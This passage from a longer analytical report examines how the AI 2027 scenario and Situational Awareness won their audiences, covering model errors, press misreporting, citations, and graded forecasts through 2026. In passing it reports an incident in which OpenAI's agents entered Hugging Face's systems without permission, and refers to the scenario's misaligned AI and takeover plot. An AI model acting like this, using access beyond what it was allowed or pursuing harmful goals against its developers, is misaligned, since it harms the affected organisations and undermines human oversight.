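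Papers with supplements tended to be better, at least in the editors' judgment. *JAMA* accepted 3.9% of submissions with a supplement and 0.3% of those without. An appendix is therefore some evidence of quality even to a reader who doesn't open it, though *JAMA* still rejected 96% of the papers that had one.

Long assessments for governments have a similar problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a Summary for Policymakers with each of its long reports. Painter (2015) interviewed 30 people who used the reports or communicated climate science for *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication*. They included officials, journalists and business people, and most were in Britain. They generally respected the science but found even the summaries too difficult for policymakers, and many wanted a two-page "summary of the summary". Painter didn't measure what anyone read,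 but most interviewees knew the reports and sympathised with the panel, so a typical official may well read less than they did.

Scientists write the IPCC's summary and governments approve it, so a minister who reads only the summary is still relying on people who know the full report. *AI 2027* had no similar process for the summaries journalists wrote.

### The year in the title

The title gives the authors' most likely year, and a footnote on the front page explained that their medians were later. The footnote didn't give Kokotajlo's median, which was 2028. It linked to a supplement that gave its own authors' medians, but Kokotajlo wasn't one of them.

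Careful readers could therefore make mistakes too. A blogger who wrote a long commentary on titotal's critique said that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo explained that he had moved it before publication, when it was too late to rewrite the story.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed errors in press coverage of its new model. It said that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the project used to be confident about 2027. It also said that The Guardian, the Daily Mirror, The Independent and The Washington Post had compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's output, which is closer to a median. The same four newspapers had attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the dates came from Lifland's inputs.

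Together, such errors can make a change in forecast look much larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, so neither moved by more than four years. But a reader who takes 2027 as the old forecast and mistakes Lifland's new median for Kokotajlo's would think the forecast had slipped by seven or eight years.

The headlines vary in accuracy. The Guardian's, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", is fair, since Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and the headline includes the word "possible". Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which is wrong even about the story, where almost everyone dies in 2030 and in only one of the two endings.

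The list comes from people with a grievance, but they accepted part of the blame. They said the comparison of mode with median was "tricky" to avoid because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They were less at fault over the inputs. Lifland said on AXRP that the website had labeled the values as his, right next to the graphs. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, because he is better known.

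These articles discussed a model released in December 2025, so they came out after 22 November, when the team added its clarification about modes and medians to *AI 2027*'s front page. The articles still made the error that the clarification addressed, even though it was in the most visible place available.

### The graph that the model didn't draw

*AI 2027* plotted METR's measurements of time horizon and a curve that bent sharply upwards, in a box explaining why the authors forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the chart with new AI models added. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models "land on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo was more cautious, writing that it was "way too early to call" but that the new data seemed consistent with the prediction.

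titotal noticed that the caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, while the timelines model used 10%, and asked Lifland about it. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve. The team had drawn a simpler one and adjusted it to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story, so the curve couldn't also be evidence for that date. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time.

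Some of the data were wrong too. The original chart left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models in METR's data, and put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, at 30 minutes when it should have been 15. The team told titotal that the two missing time horizons were too short to be meaningful. But titotal found it odd to leave out GPT-3, at two seconds, but include GPT-3.5, at eight, and pointed out that the curve looked worse with the missing points added. Later versions of the chart included them.

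Well after the critique, the team discovered that the curve also had a bug. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the time horizon itself. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so doing it twice takes 4 to 256, while doubling the number twice takes 4 to 16. The resulting curve was at the edge of what the real model produced. It rose too fast in 2025 but ended up in a similar place by the start of 2027.

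In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, the team apologised for the bug. It agreed that it should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly, but thought titotal had exaggerated the problem. It argued that most people who saw the chart on social media had never heard of the timelines model and would have taken the curve as a picture of the story's events. The team also said the mistake had understated its case, because a typical run of the real model was lower in 2025, so the new measurements would have landed above it and looked like stronger evidence for early dates.

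The last point is correct, but evidence for early dates is not necessarily evidence for the model. Someone who saw new measurements land on a curve called a prediction could reasonably conclude that the forecasters' method had passed a test. If the chart had shown a typical run of the model, they would have seen that the method had underestimated progress. One forum commenter worried that "the math lends credibility without being that relevant to the real decisions". The chart is a good example, because anyone who assumed that a model had produced it would have given it the authority of a model's output.

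### Do the citations support the text?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that *AI 2027* repeatedly misrepresents the papers it cites. The main example concerns a training method in which an AI spends extra computation to find better answers, and a new version then learns to produce such answers quickly. In the story, self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before" but brings huge returns in early 2027. The link for the minor successes leads to a paper that tested a version of the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The paper left a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work.

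The critic is right that success on toy problems isn't success with general intelligence, so a reader who trusted the link would overestimate how far the method had got. But the link supports only the claim about minor successes. The huge returns are part of the forecast, and no paper from before 2027 could document them. Saying that the method had worked on toy problems would have fixed the sentence.

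The critic's second example is weaker. The story describes a company using "techniques that utilize AIs to train other AIs" to teach a model its rules, and a footnote after those words cites a paper on such techniques. The critic objected that the paper doesn't prove AIs can reason, but the footnote is attached to the claim about training, which the paper does support. These two examples don't establish a pattern of misrepresentation, but they show how much work it takes to check a citation. A reader has to follow the link, read the paper and work out which part of the sentence it is meant to support. If *AI 2027*'s readers click on references as rarely as Wikipedia's, nearly all of them trust the citations without checking.

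### Who checked, and was it soon enough?

Many dozens and perhaps hundreds of people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, according to one contributor, who called it the most intense round of feedback they had seen for a big writing project. But most of that attention went to the story. A member of the team wrote that everyone who got the later drafts also got the write-up of the timelines model, and that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The team did ask a few people, mostly forecasters from FutureSearch, to review that forecast, but mainly wanted their estimates for the inputs. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. The team also sent Gary Marcus the full website, and he said he had read "a little piece" of it in draft.

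Peter Johnson was the first to spot important problems after publication, but he didn't write a long post about them. titotal's critique, written in spare time, appeared about eleven weeks after the scenario. The policy writer who had run the code and distrusted its accelerating curve still missed many of the other problems, as *The practical value of flawed models* acknowledges.

Tyler Cowen wrote that the critique vindicated his demand for peer review and formal models. The blogger who had misdated Kokotajlo's change of mind replied that the critique *was* peer review, and that the system had worked. A commenter disagreed, because journal reviewers would have examined the model before the public saw it. The commenter added that most of the audience would see pages of serious-looking analysis and assume the authors knew what they were talking about.

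The commenter has the better argument about timing. In the three medical journals, 75% of an article's use came within two months of publication. If *AI 2027*'s audience followed the same pattern, most of its readers had finished with it before titotal's critique appeared. But journal reviewers seldom comment on supplements, so Cowen's remedy might not have exposed the errors either. The team advertised payments for criticism, and offering them before publication would probably have helped readers more than sending the model to a journal.

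### Whose beliefs did the corrections reach?

Publishing the code led to a better model and changed the minds of the authors and some people who follow such arguments closely, but there is little sign that it corrected the beliefs of most other readers. One forum commenter reported that most people they had talked to about *AI 2027* outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the supplements' models hadn't generated the story. Kokotajlo replied that this undersold the supplements, some of which had shaped the plot. Still, if those people were typical, many readers believed the story had a firmer basis than it did. A contributor to the project wondered whether it would have been better to leave the supplements out.

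Lifland thought many readers had rightly moved towards believing that powerful AI could arrive soon. But he told AXRP he was disappointed by how little good work had built on the scenario, given the attention it received.

Newspapers did tell the wider public that the forecasters now expected AI later, but their reports contained the errors described above, and the headlines gave the change of date without the reasons for it. The team has also added a disclaimer that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but the disclaimer is in the timelines supplement, so only readers who open that appendix will see it.

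## Did the numbers win AI 2027 and Situational Awareness their audience?

People who never opened *AI 2027*'s supplements could have trusted the story more because they had heard that the supplements existed. Many of those who promoted, praised or attacked the scenario explained why. People don't always know what persuaded them, but without an experiment, their stated reasons are some of the best evidence available.

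### The vice president and other readers

Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in its first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on shows including the New York Times' technology podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme. Lifland told Filan that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

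The most prominent reader was the US vice president, JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo on a New York Times podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance, the next guest, said in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read *AI 2027*.

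Nothing Vance said suggests that he accepted its forecast. When Douthat suggested that he was predicting relatively slow change, Vance agreed and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had not reduced the number of bank tellers. He worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. He mentioned no chart or model. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

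Readers on one forum disagreed about that answer. One thought *AI 2027* had failed if its aim was to get the White House to take a pause seriously, while another thought it a remarkable success that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable. But Douthat had raised the idea of a pause, and Americans worried about competition with China long before the scenario appeared. The answer is therefore weak evidence of the scenario's influence either way.

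The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily when Kokotajlo moved his dates later. According to Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Krishnan felt that he had been "sold a bill of goods". If so, the date had mattered to him, though he may also have been using the change to criticize people he already disagreed with. Marcus also claimed that the country had built its entire AI policy around the idea that AGI was close, and that the White House took its cues from podcasts that treated *AI 2027* uncritically. That claim fits poorly with Vance's expectation of slow change.

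Kokotajlo testified before the Senate in September 2026. He began by saying that forecasting AI had been part of his job at OpenAI, and that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His five-minute talk mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor any model. It did include a forecast, introduced with "I personally would guess", of a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Much of his evidence was an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents got into the company Hugging Face's systems without permission. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the incident loomed over the whole hearing.

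### The reasons people gave

Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, launched it on Astral Codex Ten with a post that led with the people behind it rather than the models. The post opened with a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and said he had got it nearly all right. It then described his dramatic break with OpenAI and listed the team's credentials, including Lifland's first place in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND. It mentioned the "receipts" in the research section only near the end.

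One forum reader reported responding that way. The reader had never relied much on the technical analysis and had changed their mind only because people with a good record held these intuitions. Learning how far judgment had shaped the models therefore mattered little to this reader, but they said they would have been disappointed if they had thought the forecast simply extrapolated trends.

Other people valued the modelling itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* called *AI 2027* the most detailed public model of a rapid transformation by AI. Steve Newman, who writes that newsletter, used the takeoff supplement to make a precise objection, where otherwise he could have said only that the story seemed too fast. By the *AI 2027* team's summary, the supplement fit about a century of research into roughly a year by speeding it up 250 times. Newman replied that the part of a job that stays slow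 limits the pace of the whole. This is Amdahl's law, and Kwa's simpler model uses the same arithmetic. A speedup of 250 requires that no more than 0.4% of the work stays slow, and Newman expected at least one larger bottleneck. The team endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AIs better than the best people at every research task would leave no slow human steps. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold them back.

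Such engagement was the exception. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarised eleven videos, posts and comments from the first weeks, and by their account only three dealt with a supplement. One was Newman's. The other two came from Peter Johnson, who later received a bounty for finding errors, and the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained. When Lifland referred the host to the timelines supplement, he replied that he had seen it, and that it did not address two of his four main concerns and assumed away a third. The remaining eight mostly recounted the story or argued about its content, such as whether China would fall behind, whether tariffs would delay data centres, and why a misaligned AI would let people catch it.

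The team chose which reactions to include, so the count is only a rough guide. It also measures what people discussed, which may differ from what impressed them. A reader could trust the story because of its appendix and still prefer to talk about China.

Supporters sometimes used the models to answer doubts in settings where nobody could check the models. In his launch post, Alexander suggested a drinking game for the Patel interview, with a sip whenever Patel asked about bottlenecks and a shot whenever Kokotajlo replied that his model already included them. Kokotajlo may have meant his general picture of events rather than the published code. The code for the timelines model lacked at least one bottleneck, the need for computing power to run experiments, which the team later had to add.

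Lifland made the most direct admission when he wrote, after titotal's critique, that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the length of the supplementary research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought this reasoning was mostly sound but that people could misinterpret it.

Length is some evidence of effort, but it is also the only property of an appendix that people can appreciate without reading it, so it will appeal most to those who can't judge the rest. After Johnson and titotal reported errors in the supplements, one method's estimated chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell by nearly half, but the supplements were as long as before. Anyone who trusted the original estimate because of their length gave it unearned authority, though nobody knows how many people did so.

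### Alexander's drafts

Lifland explained the scenario's success differently. He told Filan that Alexander had spent much less time on the project than the other authors but was "probably a very large contributor to the success", because he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues also credit Alexander with "the fun parts" of the text.

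The AI 2027 team chose to write a story partly for its effect on readers. Lifland said a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it. Good prose, unlike the supplements, can account for both effects.

But Alexander was also already a well-known blogger. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he hoped his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to discuss a famine. If his involvement doubled the audience, there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from his writing and how much from his existing followers.

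### What the sceptics thought was doing the work

Marcus pointed to particular techniques, which the novelist Ewan Morrison had helped him find. For example, when the story reaches Agent-3, it moves from technical matters to politics. Readers learn that the president has seen an early version and that his advisers think AGI is imminent, but they don't learn much about how anyone built it, so the characters' belief takes the place of an explanation. Marcus also cited the appendix as evidence against the story, since only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. Still, he thought the authors' expertise made them worth listening to.

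Then he produced a number of his own. Marcus supposed that the story needed eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight is

0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 26 billion.

Marcus supposed a 5% chance for each step and concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid than to see every step happen. With a 50% chance for each step, the chance of all of them happening is 1 in 256, and with 80% it is about 1 in 6. Marcus was open about supposing the 5%, but no measurement supports it, and the steps in a story about fast progress are not independent. Readers who remember the asteroid but forget the assumed 5% would give a sceptic's figure the same unearned authority that Marcus objects to in *AI 2027*.

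Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that shares its authors with the book *The AI Con*, is closer to titotal's view. It describes the scenario as fan fiction "masquerading as science and/or serious policy advice", and its polished website as a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. The website is plainly polished, and the scenario's authors did want policymakers to read it, but neither fact shows that the polish persuaded them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) explains the attention more simply, saying that bold claims are the best way to get noticed in technology.

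Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people are biased towards quantified risks, disagree with *AI 2027* for reasons that have little to do with its simulations. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, and how being committed to one worldview makes it hard to understand another.

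In November 2025 they nevertheless signed a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. It came out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft, which the others revised until all five accepted it.

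The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought AIs might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but that nobody should be very surprised if AIs still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team only barely accepted that date and has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the two sides may no longer agree on it. On policy, both wanted more transparency from AI companies and opposed giving current AIs control of critical systems.

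The largest remaining disagreements were about what the measurements mean. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think scores on tests such as RE-Bench are important evidence of how soon AIs will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AIs to reach the same scores, but they think these tests are poor measures of real work, and they expect people to outperform AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides could look at the same chart of rising scores and keep their opinions. The chart can't establish that the tests resemble the job, so it can persuade only readers who already accept that they do.

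### Trend lines without a simulation

*Situational Awareness* reached influential readers with much simpler mathematics. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essays on X, repeating their forecast of AGI by 2027 without commenting on the method behind it. The investment firm he named after the essays managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. Its investors had reasons to trust him besides the charts, including his time at OpenAI, so the money is only weak evidence of what the essays achieved.

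Anyone can redo the main calculation by hand. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, it grows by a factor of 10⁴ in four years. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, the same increase would take

4 / log₁₀(5) ≈ 5.7 years.

So halving the yearly factor delays the result by less than two years. Readers of *AI 2027* had to run code to learn how its timelines model responded to a similar change.

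Critics attacked both halves of Aschenbrenner's argument, the growth rate and the comparison of AI models with schoolchildren. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that he had underestimated how much shortages of energy and data would slow the growth of AI. His growth rate has held up well so far, as Epoch AI later put the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. The comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker. Much of the evidence for calling GPT-4 a smart high-schooler came from exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to tests applies here too. An AI that passes a teenager's exams may not be able to do a teenager's summer job. Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on both halves, and a more exact growth rate would not strengthen the comparison.

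### What the comparisons can show about cause

Several works on the future of AI found large audiences without a published simulation.

| Work | Form | Simulation | Sign of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | Story | No | Kokotajlo's most popular blog post |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Essays | No | Ivanka Trump recommended it |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Story | Yes | Almost a million visitors in weeks |
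| *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) | Essay | No | Far more readers than its authors expected |

A work doesn't need a simulation to find a wide audience. Timing also seems to have mattered. The works in the last two rows reached opposite conclusions in very different forms, but within the same month both were read more widely than their authors expected, according to Asterisk.

The table can't show whether *AI 2027* would have done as well without its models, because it includes only successes. Suppose ten scenarios come with a model and 1,000 don't, and that two of the ten and 20 of the 1,000 become famous. Then 20 of the 22 famous scenarios have no model, even though a scenario with a model was ten times as likely to become famous (20% against 2%). Even that difference might not be due to the models, because authors who can afford to build one can probably also afford a good website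 and months of editing.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario doesn't settle the question either. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described a world in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They called it a recommendation and "*not* a prediction", and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) did the same in their summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Lawfare used the term "scenario scrutiny" for this approach of testing a policy by working out in detail how it would unfold.

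But *AI 2040* has quantitative backing too. One reader noticed that a footnote, citing the authors' economic model, had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This presumably meant 200-fold growth, since the next sentence made people about 200 times richer, but even that is about 70% a year for ten years. The scenario also predicts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted. Even if the story is called a recommendation, it matters whether these figures are sound, because the benefits of the plan depend on them.

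Similarly, any attention *AI 2040* received was partly a result of *AI 2027*'s fame. Axios introduced it as the work of the group behind *AI 2027* and mentioned that Vance had read the earlier scenario.

The numbers could also have won readers for *AI 2027* indirectly. A podcast host who respects the research might invite the authors on, and listeners might then follow the story without hearing about any of the parameters. The models would then have helped greatly even though most readers ignored them. The AI Futures Project could test the direct effect with its next scenario by hiding the link to the research from a random half of visitors, then comparing how many in each group finish and share the story. The indirect effect would be much harder to measure because it may depend on a few dozen hosts and editors, many of whom know the authors personally.

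## Have the forecasts since earned authority by being right?

A forecast can also earn trust by turning out right. Weather forecasters have earned it this way because anyone can check how often it rained on the thousands of days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. *AI 2027* makes many predictions too, but they are all part of one story about how fast AI improves. Its figures for test scores, revenue and computing power will therefore tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether progress is fast.

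A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the errors of n predictions have an average correlation of r, the predictions are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 15 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 15/8, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is invented, but even a correlation of 0.3 leaves fewer than three.

The early predictions are also the least informative about the rest of the scenario. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, did not strongly disagree with the scenario about the near future. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence of which side is right about superhuman AI.

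### About two-thirds of the predicted pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculates a pace for each of the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. A pace of 1 means real progress matched the story, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, the leading AI company was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story it reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. Growth that takes two or three months in the story took about six, so the pace was between a third and a half.

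| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the less flattering method of averaging within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was less central.

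It also affects the dates. In the story, AIs start to take over AI research at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

or until December 2027. The lowest average gives spring 2028 and the highest gives May 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the 65% estimate to mid-2028.

Whether the time-horizon forecast looked accurate depended just as much on the choice of curve. AIs were improving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the timelines model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the team had circulated.

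A note added in July raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the August range isn't strictly comparable with the earlier estimate. They also acknowledged that parts of the plot had been wrong. In the story, China has merged its AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

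The authors published a spreadsheet of their numerical grades, which lets others check them, but grading the written descriptions took more judgment. The story described coding AIs that took instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors doubted that this was especially common, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because people were using AIs more autonomously. They also acknowledged that one passage had already been true when they published it.

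### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. They took five months instead of four, which is 80% of the predicted pace. That verdict was generous about coding, since at the end of the year the best SWE-bench score was still below the scenario's figure for mid-2025. The review also acknowledged that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

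A fairer test is whether *AI 2027* did better than other forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several and ranked it among the most accurate. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had consistently underestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027* deserves credit for how it compared, although Todd took the overall pace from the *AI 2027* team's own grading.

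Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a much harsher verdict using data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the tasks on *AI 2027*'s curve were 111 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's AIs could reliably handle tasks of only about 12 minutes.

The curve, however, was a forecast of performance on METR's test tasks, and Naam compared it with performance on messier work. A gap of that size is stronger evidence that the tests are a poor guide to the job than that the forecast of test results was bad. The gap still matters for the story, because its plot depends on AIs that can do the job. Anthropic hadn't published comparable data, so Naam couldn't check whether its AIs were further ahead.

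### Away from 2027 and back again

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in April and August 2026. Together, the two 2026 revisions made Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder each about two years earlier.

The April revision came mainly from faster growth in time horizons, but the AI Futures Project also pointed to evidence outside the tests. Anthropic's coding tool had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AIs would soon automate their work. The forecasters gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that they would have good grounds to doubt such automation by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected it.

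A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder, an easier milestone, until 2030.

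The forecast date moved several years later and then several years earlier within two years, so it was never firmly established. The biggest reason for the latest move was a single report. Forecasters should still change their minds when they get new evidence, and these had said they would move in both directions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment.

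The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, METR estimated, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, gives

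1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which matches the speedup that Lifland and colleagues used. They calculated that the story doesn't reach this level until five months later, around April 2027, so on this measure the real world was ahead of *AI 2027*. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic gives only about 1.3.

The reversal is striking because AI's contribution to research had been one of the story's worst results. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it to be well behind the story's pace, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. Nobody can observe that contribution directly. The apparent change from far behind to five months ahead in nine months could reflect real acceleration, but it could also reflect the uncertainty in both estimates.

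Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that the redactions cover the reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

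Readers of this report have to rely on METR's reputation for the 80% figure, which was a guess. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had an appendix that its readers could have opened, even if few did.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra estimated that the main finding would imply that AI speeds up researchers' labour about ten times. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so AI would have to make algorithms improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, AI would have to speed up their labour by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. The estimate of ten also allows for discoveries getting harder.

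Informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported a speedup of about 12 times, seem to support this but are weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people find such speedups hard to estimate.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that even a sevenfold speedup is implausible, because if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep that speedup. The figure fits a model in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Under that model, a company without the speedup would need 7² = 49 times as many people to match it, so a company with the speedup could lose 48 of every 49 researchers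 and be no worse off than if it had kept them all and lost the speedup.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of their staff. This implies a speedup of

1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3,

which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. The comparison does have a weakness, because OpenAI asked about using its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The 1.3 therefore leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave.

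Tadepalli suggests another cause for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments could by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Anthropic's figures on how much computing power it uses for experiments would help settle the matter, but they aren't public.

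Another objection is that an AI might do AI research superbly and still lack the data to master other work, such as medicine or law. METR's evidence doesn't address the step from AI research to other work, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who already doubted that step. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind has largely caught up on public tests without reporting a similar acceleration, which would be odd if automated research were now decisive.

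The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have replied to these objections. Even some people who share its general outlook were more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

### A right date for the wrong reason

The story's date of 2027 now looks more plausible than it did in early 2026. The forecasts have returned to that date, but 2027 hasn't begun, so we can't yet tell whether they are right.

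If superhuman AI researchers do arrive in 2027, that will say little about the accelerating curve in the original timelines model. Suppose that curve gave a 30% chance of arrival that year and a steady trend gave 20%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that the curve is right at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%.

Acceleration can also have causes that the model left out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress without AIs automating any research. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025.

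A 2027 arrival would fit the later models poorly. Correcting the first model moved its dates away from 2027, its replacement moved them further away, and the speedup that METR reported was very unlikely under the August version. Kokotajlo's expectation from early 2024, before any of these models existed, would have been closer, which would be a point in favour of his judgment.

The takeover would remain untested. No current measurement can check the story's account of its AIs' goals the way a test score can check its account of their coding. An AI could arrive exactly on schedule and still do what its developers intended, or it could acquire harmful goals quite different from Agent-4's.

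### The 2021 forecast

*AI 2027* also started with some authority from an earlier success. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that "previous forecasting successes" partly informed it. The best known of these is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It has a good reputation, though he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

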